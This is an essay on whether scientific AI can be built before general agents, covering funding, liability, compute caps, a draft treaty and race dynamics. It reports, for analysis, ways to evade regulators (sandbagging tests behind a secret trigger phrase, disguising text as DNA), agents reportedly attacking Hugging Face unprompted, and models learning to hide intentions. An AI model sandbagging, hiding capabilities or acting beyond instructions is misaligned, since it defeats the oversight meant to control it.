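Microsoft announced something close to a science-first plan in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who then led Microsoft's AI division, described highly advanced AI that would focus on particular problems, work mostly within one field, and have limited autonomy. He set up a new team to build it and argued that several superhuman systems for separate fields would be easier to contain and align than one system that could do everything.

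Suleyman's best example was medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases for doctors to diagnose. He reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of them, while human doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. These are Microsoft's own figures, and success on published cases is easier to measure than success in helping patients in a clinic. Still, the task suits a specialised system because each case has a known diagnosis to check the answer against.

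The announcement listed an AI companion as the first application, medicine as the second and clean energy as the third. The companion would be cheap, available to everyone who wants one, and would help people learn, be productive and get things done. A companion that helps anyone with almost anything is a general assistant, and one that also acts for its user is on the way to being a general agent. Suleyman wanted it to be safe and supportive, but the companion he described has little in common with AlphaFold.

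Suleyman also did not say how much autonomy would be too much, or promise to finish the medical system before releasing the companion. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Microsoft is keeping to the plan. Aguirre's proposal is much easier to check, because it names the combination of properties that a developer must avoid. Suleyman did acknowledge that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster, and he thought companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this.

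Microsoft has since joined the companies offering AI products to biologists. Its product, Quine, serves a particular field, as Suleyman promised, but it is a general model adapted for science. Companies can build such products without delaying their general assistants.

### Can general products pay for science?

Revenue from general products can pay for science, and Google's support for DeepMind is the clearest example. A large company with other income can fund research that takes years and even give the results away, whereas a small company that depends on selling its discoveries can rarely do either.

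There have been fewer results so far than Hassabis would like. At Stanford in June 2026, he said that there should be 20 AlphaFolds, and that AI companies needed to stop talking about curing cancer and actually do it. Slow clinical trials explain some of the shortfall, but the shortfall also suggests that a boom in general AI does not automatically produce one in specialised research systems.

Even generous funding of this kind would not put science first. A company might earn $10 billion a year from assistants and spend $500 million of it on specialised science and $5 billion on better general models. If its revenue doubled and it kept the same proportions, annual spending would rise by $500 million for science and $5 billion for general models. Patients may well benefit, and general agents will probably arrive sooner. Under the earlier break-even condition, people would be safer only if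 protective research sped up by more than progress towards general AI, and the company's cancer research, however valuable, would not count as protective.

A developer could stay closer to the science-first order by selling a general model that only answers questions and using the income to pay for research. Aguirre and Drexler would both allow such a product, and chatbots of roughly this kind created the market for general assistants. The developer would give up the larger income from agents that replace workers and, if Gwern is right that agents have an economic advantage, would also lose customers to companies that sold them.

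Science might eventually pay for itself. Hassabis hopes that Isomorphic can cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or even less. Drugs for diseases common in rich countries would then earn enough to fund drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, which would not need to make a profit. This plan would not depend on selling general agents. But Isomorphic cannot earn anything from drug sales until a drug passes its trials, and the company had not begun any trials by late 2026. In the June 2026 interview that McDowell published, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year. A drug started now would usually take longer than that to develop. Until the first drugs are on sale, a parent company, patient investors or public funds would have to pay for the work.

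## What could funders and governments do to change the order?

Funders can make scientific results arrive sooner, but paying for science doesn't slow the development of general agents. Governments can slow it by making general agents more expensive to build, capping the computing power that goes into them, or banning the largest training runs. Stronger measures are more likely to put science first, but no government has adopted the strongest ones. The strongest measures would also need a legal line between research systems and general ones. A limit on computing power would be the simplest line to draw, but some existing biology models used nearly as much computing power as a large language model.

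### Money, data and computing time

The Genesis Mission is the American government's main AI-for-science programme. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that federal commitments exceed $5 billion and that more than 15 agencies are contributing.

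It is unclear how much of this is new money. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If those reports are right, Genesis may change how American scientists work without adding much science.

The project grants announced so far are much smaller than the headline figure. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that $293 million was available for the first round. Universities lead 168 of the projects and national laboratories lead 87. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026) announces 12 more awards, which are larger and worth $159 million in total, and reports 297 projects in the first year.

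Many of these projects build specialised systems or collect data for them. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size, which could help train models that predict RNA structure, as the Protein Data Bank helped train AlphaFold. The University of Washington will build tools for designing enzymes, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate its demonstration fusion device.

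But Genesis also gives scientists general models. Its shared platform includes a gateway to frontier models, along with simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that AI models can call (FedScoop, *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). Argonne National Laboratory runs a related service that offers language models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as models built for particular sciences (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*).

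Hansen, in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*, counts at least 24 technology companies that have agreed to help with the mission, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports $2.4 billion in contributions from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly half as much as the federal commitment. Scientists can use credits for computer chips to train a protein model, but credits from a company that sells a general model will mostly pay for using that model.

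European programmes started with less money. Britain's AI for Science Strategy of November 2025 provided up to £137 million, and the European Union launched a €107 million pilot called RAISE the same month. Both fund data, computing time and researchers, and neither requires scientists to avoid general models. Britain has also put up to £8 million into OpenBind, a project to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. That funding favours specialised systems because it pays for the measurements they learn from.

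Some philanthropists pay for specialised models directly. Biohub, which Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund with about $1 billion a year, took on the team behind the protein model ESM3 in 2025. The nonprofit Arc Institute built Evo 2, a model of DNA, with help from Nvidia. LawZero's donors are instead funding a different design of general system.

### Why money alone leaves the order unchanged

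Funding science brings scientific results sooner but doesn't delay general agents. Genesis aims to double scientific productivity by about 2035, while Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. If both are right, Genesis will reach its goal about five years after AGI arrives. Extra money that saved three years would still leave it two years behind. If AGI took until 2040, Genesis would come first without any steering, and the extra money would only widen its lead.

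The programme could even shorten both paths, because access to national laboratory data and simulators makes general agents more useful. Some of the research is also about computing itself. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes a project at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, that aims to cut the time it takes to design custom chips from months to minutes. These chips are for extreme cold and radiation, but faster design methods might also help companies that make AI chips.

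A funder who cared about the order could spend the same money on the "Apollo project" for controllable AI that Keep the Future Human proposes. The project has four parts: security mechanisms built into AI chips, methods for proving that a program has a property such as an off-switch, a national effort to rewrite software to be verifiably secure, and a scientific programme run by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Genesis resembles the fourth part. Unlike grants for fusion or enzyme research, the other three would make limits on general AI easier to enforce.

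Funders can also attach conditions to grants, such as requiring that people approve each experiment or that a dataset go only to teams building narrow models. But these conditions apply only to those who accept the money, and a company that earns tens of billions of dollars from general products has little reason to change course for a research grant.

### Rules that burden general agents more

Governments can instead make general agents slower and more expensive to develop than specialised systems. Aguirre proposes doing this through liability, licensing and limits on computing power.

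He would apply strict liability, which holds even when no one was careless, to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Everyone responsible for such a system would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This could deter them where a fine on the company would not. Courts could also order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

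A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. It would usually do this with a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low. A government agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case. AlphaFold's developers could easily make that argument, but the developers of a general agent would have to guarantee that people can control it.

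Licensing would follow the same pattern. Aguirre sorts systems by how many of the three properties they have to a high degree, and adds a ceiling on computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
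| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, with an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

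Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. That speed needs about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips. The training total would include the computation used to train any larger model that produced the training data. Otherwise a developer could train a huge model, use it to teach a smaller one, and report only the smaller one.

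The cap alone would probably not make scientific AI come before general agents. Aguirre set it above the training compute of every model that existed in early 2025, and he accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. A regulator would also have to keep lowering the cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute required falls to a third each year, then after four years 10^27 FLOP will be enough to train a model that would have needed 81 times as much at the start.

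Aguirre relies on the cap mainly to stop superintelligence, so liability and licensing would have to delay the general agents that fall below the cap. He thinks legislators could strengthen liability quickly, since they would not need to write detailed technical standards first. The effect on the order is hard to predict, because a developer that expected large profits might accept the legal risk, especially if it thought a serious accident was unlikely.

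The EU's AI Act already treats the two kinds of system differently. It exempts AI built solely for scientific research and places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. This adds costs, but companies can comply and still build general agents.

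### A ban with exemptions

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, with a limit on training a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

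| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | International approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The free zone would suit a university. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of 16 H100 chips to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have to move any larger cluster into a monitored facility. For a run in the middle band, the developer would submit all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

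The draft also restricts research into methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without crossing the limits. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips too. Such restrictions have some precedent. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, and American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946.

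Such a treaty would delay more capable general agents, possibly by decades. Scientists could still build small specialised models and use existing general ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up some benefits of AI and that governments do not yet have the political will for a treaty. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs and then binding limits. It is unclear whether the limits would hold if a country stayed outside the treaty.

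The draft treaty has become less effective at putting science first since its publication, because it lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. By 2026, general agents were doing parts of AI research. A treaty signed now would come too late to put science ahead of capable general agents, unless it also restricted what those agents may do. Scher and colleagues warned that such restrictions would be more invasive than controls on training.

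### Three biology models against the thresholds

The draft would treat AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 differently, although all three do specialised work. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, ESM3 designs proteins, and Evo 2 analyses and generates DNA sequences.

| Model | Training compute | A new run of the same size under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 4 × 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
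| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned, by a margin of 7% |
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned, at about twice the limit |

The figure for ESM3 comes from its developer, and the other two are estimates. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of pieces of data it reads. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and read about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so

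6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24.

AlphaFold 3 was trained on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for about 20 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, that comes to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The university cluster could do that much computation in about a month, but the laboratory would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors before starting.

None of the three comes near Aguirre's reporting level of 10^25 FLOP, so his computing limits would not affect them. The draft's limits are lower, but no single limit separates scientific AI from general AI. The general language model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, only about a third more than Evo 2. A limit set between the two would soon stop separating them, because better methods would let developers train an equally capable language model with less computing than Evo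 2 used.

The draft therefore has two kinds of exemption. The one for research is broad and explicitly covers scientific discovery, drug discovery and materials science. The one for large training runs is narrower. It covers safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the treaty's technical body considers safe, but it does not name scientific discovery. A biologist could be free to study DNA with AI but still need special permission to train a large model for that work.

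If the developers of Evo 2 asked to train a successor with ten times as much computing power, the technical body would first have to decide whether a model of DNA counts as medical technology. The model might help doctors interpret mutations, but it might equally help somebody breed wheat. If it did not count, the head of the technical body could still declare it safe, and either the United States or China could veto that decision.

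The body would also have to examine how the model works. Runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list, and a larger run would presumably face at least the same check. Evo 2, for example, has an unusual network design that can process a million letters of DNA at once. Such a design might also handle very long documents, so developing a model that cannot write a sentence could still yield a method that improves general AI. The body might allow the training run but forbid the developers to publish the method, which would make the science harder for others to check or build on.

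Narrow scientific models can also be misused. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, to make it less useful for designing dangerous ones. A treaty against superintelligence gives a regulator little reason to require this precaution, since a DNA model won't try to take over. The exemption's drafters would have to specify whether "safe" also means safe from misuse by people. Aguirre's licensing scheme addresses misuse more directly, since it allows stricter treatment of narrow systems that work on dangerous subjects.

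### How could a regulator tell the two apart?

A regulator could look at a model's training data, design, test performance or uses. Each approach catches some general systems, but a determined developer could get around any one of them.

Training data is a good place for inspectors to start, because a model that has seen only DNA has had no chance to learn law or programming. A developer might try to disguise text as DNA, since a sequence of four DNA letters has 256 possible combinations, enough to give every character on a keyboard its own code. Hiding enough text to train a general language model would be difficult, though. If 1% of the passages were disguised text and inspectors could recognise it, a random check of 1,000 passages would miss all of it only about once in 23,000 tries. At Evo 2's scale, that 1% would hold around four billion words, far fewer than a modern language model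 is trained on.

Data added for good scientific reasons is a harder problem. Biologists may want to question the model in English, so its developers add scientific papers to the training data, then laboratory notes, then computer code for analysing results. At some point, these additions make the model general. A data rule would have to set a limit in advance, such as no text beyond short labels. Such a limit would be clear, but it would rule out some useful scientific models.

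The regulator would also need to know what a model had learned before its latest round of training. A company could take an old general model and train it further on only chemistry data, staying under the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, and the model would still have its abilities in law and programming.

A model's design is a weaker guide to the range of tasks it can do. ESM3 is a transformer, like the models behind chatbots, so banning transformers would stop a lot of science. Inspectors could instead check what a model can output. A network that can output only atomic positions cannot write an email. But a developer could replace the output stage and retrain the model, so the limit on its outputs lasts only while the regulator controls what happens to the finished model.

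Testing measures generality more directly. Examiners could give a protein model problems in law, programming and planning, and call it narrow if it did no better than chance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate by ability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft would let inspectors examine a model partway through training and pause the run if they found something worrying.

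A developer could cheat by training the model to fail the tests, perhaps until somebody enters a secret phrase. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that removing skills before the test and restoring them afterwards might also work. The examiners could respond by retraining the model themselves. If a few days of extra training made a protein model competent at programming, they would have good reason to treat it as general. Aguirre applies the same idea to agency by defining a passive system as one that remains unable to act by itself even after modest modification, a definition most chatbots would not meet.

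A test based on what a model is used for is the simplest to write into law and the easiest to evade. A company could describe its general model as a drug-discovery system, sign a contract with one hospital, and apply for a medical exemption. Even an honest developer cannot control what people do with a model once they have a copy. Inspectors could read records of how customers use a model, but this would expose private data. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is doing.

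Combining the tests would work better than using any one alone. A regulator could leave small models alone, inspect the data and starting point of larger ones, test whether they can be retrained into something broader, and require developers of the largest to keep their models secure. Honest biology projects could probably pass, though perhaps only after months of delay. The regulator would still miss a general system assembled from separately approved parts, unless it also examined how developers connected them.

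Some systems would pass every test of narrowness and still undermine the strategy. A program that only designs AI chips has narrow data and would fail a law exam, but it could bring general agents closer. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting the design of more efficient AI chips, no matter how narrow the program that designs them. A regulator assessing projects like Fermilab's would therefore have to judge both what the system can do and what its results could help people build.

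## Would the strategy hold up against competitors?

A company or country that gave up general agents on its own would probably delay them by only a few months, because its closest competitors are about that far behind. The strategy could survive competition if a government imposed the same limits on every company, or if the United States and China both came to believe that nobody could control the agents they were racing to build. In 2026 many people in the AI industry called for a slower pace, but none of their main proposals would replace general agents with specialised research systems.

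### Why both sides build

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose between building only science systems and building general agents. The numbers are invented and show what each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B.

| | B builds only science systems | B builds general agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds only science systems** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A builds general agents** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

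A does better by building general agents whatever B does. If B keeps to science, A gets 5 by building them and 3 by holding back. If B builds them, A gets 2 by building them and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both build general agents and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

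A penalty on building general agents can reverse the result. If the penalty is *p*, building alone is worth 5 − *p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above 2. Building alongside the other side is worth 2 − *p*, which is less than 1 when *p* is above 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice in both cases. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each side would do the opposite of what it expected the other to do, which might leave only one company building general agents.

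### Tegmark's suicide race

The table assumes that whoever builds general agents stays in control of them. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks this assumption is the mistake behind the race with China. Suppose instead that whoever builds them loses control and everyone gets 0.

| | B builds only science systems | B builds general agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds only science systems** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
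| **A builds general agents** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now never the worse choice. A side that holds back gets 3 instead of 0 if the other side also holds back, and the same payoff as building if the other side builds. This is true without a penalty or a treaty, as long as both sides believe that control will fail.

In 2024 Tegmark used this argument against a strategy that Amodei and others called the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use its military lead to pressure them and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they found it better to cooperate than to compete.

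Tegmark replied that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which may only teach the models to hide what they would do. The first AGI will probably also combine language models with memory, software tools and other programs, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

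Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. AlphaFold qualifies, and so would a self-driving car that met safety standards. Each country would set these standards for its own benefit, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to give numerical evidence that a product was safe. Tegmark says regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour. AGI could not meet a comparable standard today, so nobody could release it, and its development would also face limits. Companies would still have a strong incentive to solve the control problem, because they could sell AGI once they had.

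Tegmark expects that once the United States and China had each done this at home, they would align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. Both would become far richer from tool AI than either could by dominating the other. He also thinks AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

### What the replies get right

The most important objection in the online discussion of Tegmark's argument was that political leaders may not believe control is certain to fail. They might accept some chance of disaster if they thought the alternative was a rival's victory. Let *q* be the probability that building general agents gives everyone a payoff of 0, and assume it is the same whether one side builds or both do. The original payoffs are then multiplied by 1 − *q* whenever at least one side builds.

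| Chance of losing control (*q*) | If the other side holds back | If the other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build (5 against 3) | Build (2 against 1) |
| 20% | Build (4 against 3) | Build (1.6 against 0.8) |
| 60% | Hold back (3 against 2) | Build (0.8 against 0.4) |
| 100% | Hold back (3 against 0) | No difference (0 against 0) |

If the risk of disaster is above 40%, each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. But a government that is sure its rival will build does better by building too, even at a 60% risk. One commenter made this point about the United States and China, and said that the best strategy depends on the chance of losing control, how bad a rival's victory would be, and how likely the rival is to show restraint. Tegmark's claim that racing makes both sides careless helps his case, but the effect would have to be large. If the risk were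 60% with one builder, a second would be better off staying out only if joining raised the risk above 80%.

Other commenters doubted that a government could trust its rival's restraint, since a country could apply strict standards to consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Tegmark answered that building something that could overthrow the government would be against that government's own interest. This would deter a government only if it believed it would lose control of the AGI.

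The danger of an AI system can even give governments a reason to race to build it. A government may think it can study a dangerous system safely in a sealed laboratory, and want to build one before its rivals do. Warnings about the danger would then lead it to spend more, unless they also convinced it that the system would escape.

Restraint might also get harder to maintain. One commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring dangerous AI within reach of small data centres, and then of home computers, within about ten years. Governments would have to monitor more and more machines to enforce the ban, which matters a lot because the plan involves waiting two decades.

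Some people fear permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI, so they would rather their own country win than risk China winning. Tegmark replied that this fear does not justify building AGI without a convincing plan to control it. Both countries could keep developing strong tools they control, and deter each other as nuclear powers do.

Another gap is that his definition of a tool, which is based on control, could include an agent that works independently. The definition therefore doesn't match the payoff table's distinction between science systems and general agents.

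Tegmark's reasoning holds if control is almost certain to fail, and his critics have not shown that it won't fail. But whether governments race depends on what they believe, and in 2026 neither government appeared to believe it was in a suicide race.

### Companies have a government above them

A government can impose the penalty that companies need, for instance through the liability rules and computing caps that Aguirre and MIRI propose. Companies would find it harder to agree among themselves to hold back, partly because there are so many of them. If five developers each had a 90% chance of keeping such a promise, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would keep it is only 59%. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei rejects self-regulation as a full solution because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger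 the public.

Agreements between competitors can also be illegal, and an agreement to withhold a profitable product looks much like a cartel, whatever its purpose. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

No higher authority can hold the United States and China to an agreement, so they would have to punish violations themselves, perhaps by withholding chips or trade. Two governments that monitored each other could keep an agreement that dozens of companies could not, and could then make their own companies follow it. They would also need a way to verify compliance, such as the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty.

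### What would one side's restraint buy?

If the leading developer holds back, general agents are delayed only until the next developer reaches the same level. Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, though the gap depends on the test and the models compared. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and that it came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra two months earlier. The article also gives Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

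| Who holds back | Who probably builds the agents instead | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American company | Another American company | A few months at most |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | 4 months by the open-weight gap, 6 to 12 by Amodei's estimate |
| American and Chinese companies | Nobody close behind | As long as the agreement lasts |

These figures assume that the followers keep up their pace, but some of them learn from the leader, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If they moved at half speed once they had nothing newer to copy, a four-month gap would take eight months to close. The gap may also be wider than a comparison of released models shows, because companies test their best models privately first.

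Four months is a small gain. If AGI is about four years away, as Hassabis's forecast of around 2030 implies, four more months would give people 52 months to prepare instead of 48, or about 8% more time. But the general agents that Chen and colleagues tested were good at some kinds of safety research. If giving up such agents slowed the world's protective research by more than about 8% over the whole period, people would end up less prepared than if nobody had held back.

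Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. A year or two is three to six times the open-weight gap, so American restraint alone probably could not provide that much time.

### Is leading in science a big enough prize?

A competitor might accept losing the race for general agents if it could win something else. Suppose that, in the original payoff table, specialising in science earns a bonus *s* that a builder of general agents cannot get. If the other side builds, holding back is worth 1 + *s* and building is worth 2, so holding back is better only if the bonus is above 1. If the other side also holds back, holding back is worth 3 + *s* and building is worth 5, so the bonus must be above 2, and a penalty for building would have to be just as large to have the same effect.

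Companies that build general agents can also compete for scientific leadership, as Google and OpenAI already do, so the prospect of leadership does not reward a company for holding back on general agents. To reward that restraint, leadership would have to depend on something the agent builders lacked, such as exclusive data from a national laboratory or a health service.

Falling behind in science is more bearable because discoveries spread. A country that held back could still buy the drugs and read the papers that its rival produced. That would raise its payoff from 1, though probably not for governments that mainly fear military threats, since a better cancer drug wouldn't protect them from a rival's lead in cyberattacks.

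A cautious company might also benefit from its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. When they told the companies they had turned down, those companies usually became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His account suggests that a company can attract skilled staff through cautious practices that require little sacrifice, but giving up general agents, which Anthropic has not tried, would lose a company most of its market.

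### What the 2026 texts ask for

The calls for restraint in 2026 were mostly about how fast companies should build general AI. The table compares four texts and the American talks with China.

| Text or agreement | Main request | A slower pace? | A different kind of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Develop tools that could slow automated AI development | Only if it becomes necessary | No |
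| Amodei's essay, September | Outside evaluators, common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Yes | No |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | No |
| US–China dialogue, September | An incident hotline and more cooperation | No | No |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Laws on testing, and a waiting period before new AI helps build its successor | Yes | No, but it limits one use |

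In the July letter, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They also wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

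Amodei went further in September, asking companies to slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He said this did not mean halting training. He wanted evaluators with employee-level access inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then with governments such as China's.

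One of Amodei's arguments counts against putting science first. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers had little to study. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how AI can go wrong. By this reasoning, safety research needs capable general models, and the right time to slow down is after they exist. A supporter of science first could answer that researchers can learn from existing general models without building stronger ones. Amodei's argument supports that answer and his own plan equally well.

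Amodei's November essay contains the rule closest to this strategy. Under the law he proposes, companies could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, which is one way of putting safety research ahead of other AI research. According to *Diario TI*, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be. The waiting period would delay progress by less than its full length, since companies could continue research with their older models.

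The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and does not limit what companies build or how fast. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

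The talks with China produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline could keep one country from mistakenly retaliating after an accident, and regular contact might build some of the trust that restraint requires, but the hotline does not stop either country from building general agents.

Only a ban would rule out a kind of AI altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Companies could still build general agents below that level, so the bill would not steer them towards scientific research first unless it set the threshold quite low.

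### Who declined, and why

Trump rejected the September proposal because, in his words, "whoever wins AI, wins". The original payoff table reflects the same reasoning, with the side that builds alone getting 5. Freedom Bunker reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks argued instead that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed that advanced AI could end humanity.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for suspicion, because he wanted any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chip controls widen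 the American lead, which would make a slowdown less risky for the United States but also gives China less reason to agree to one.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel or asking anyone's permission. Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators, and Alberto reports that Hassabis supported it too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could only choose not to release what they had developed. If he is right, companies would keep racing inside their laboratories, out of public view.

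Other critics distrusted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. A social media user quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected instead that Anthropic was behind and wanted its rivals to wait. Although these accusations contradict each other, both show why a competitor is poorly placed to propose the rules. Any delay changes who is ahead, so the other companies will first suspect the proposer of seeking an advantage.

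Amodei continues to call a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make that worry manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, to show whether he objects to any pause or only to a one-sided one.

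### Did the pauses hold?

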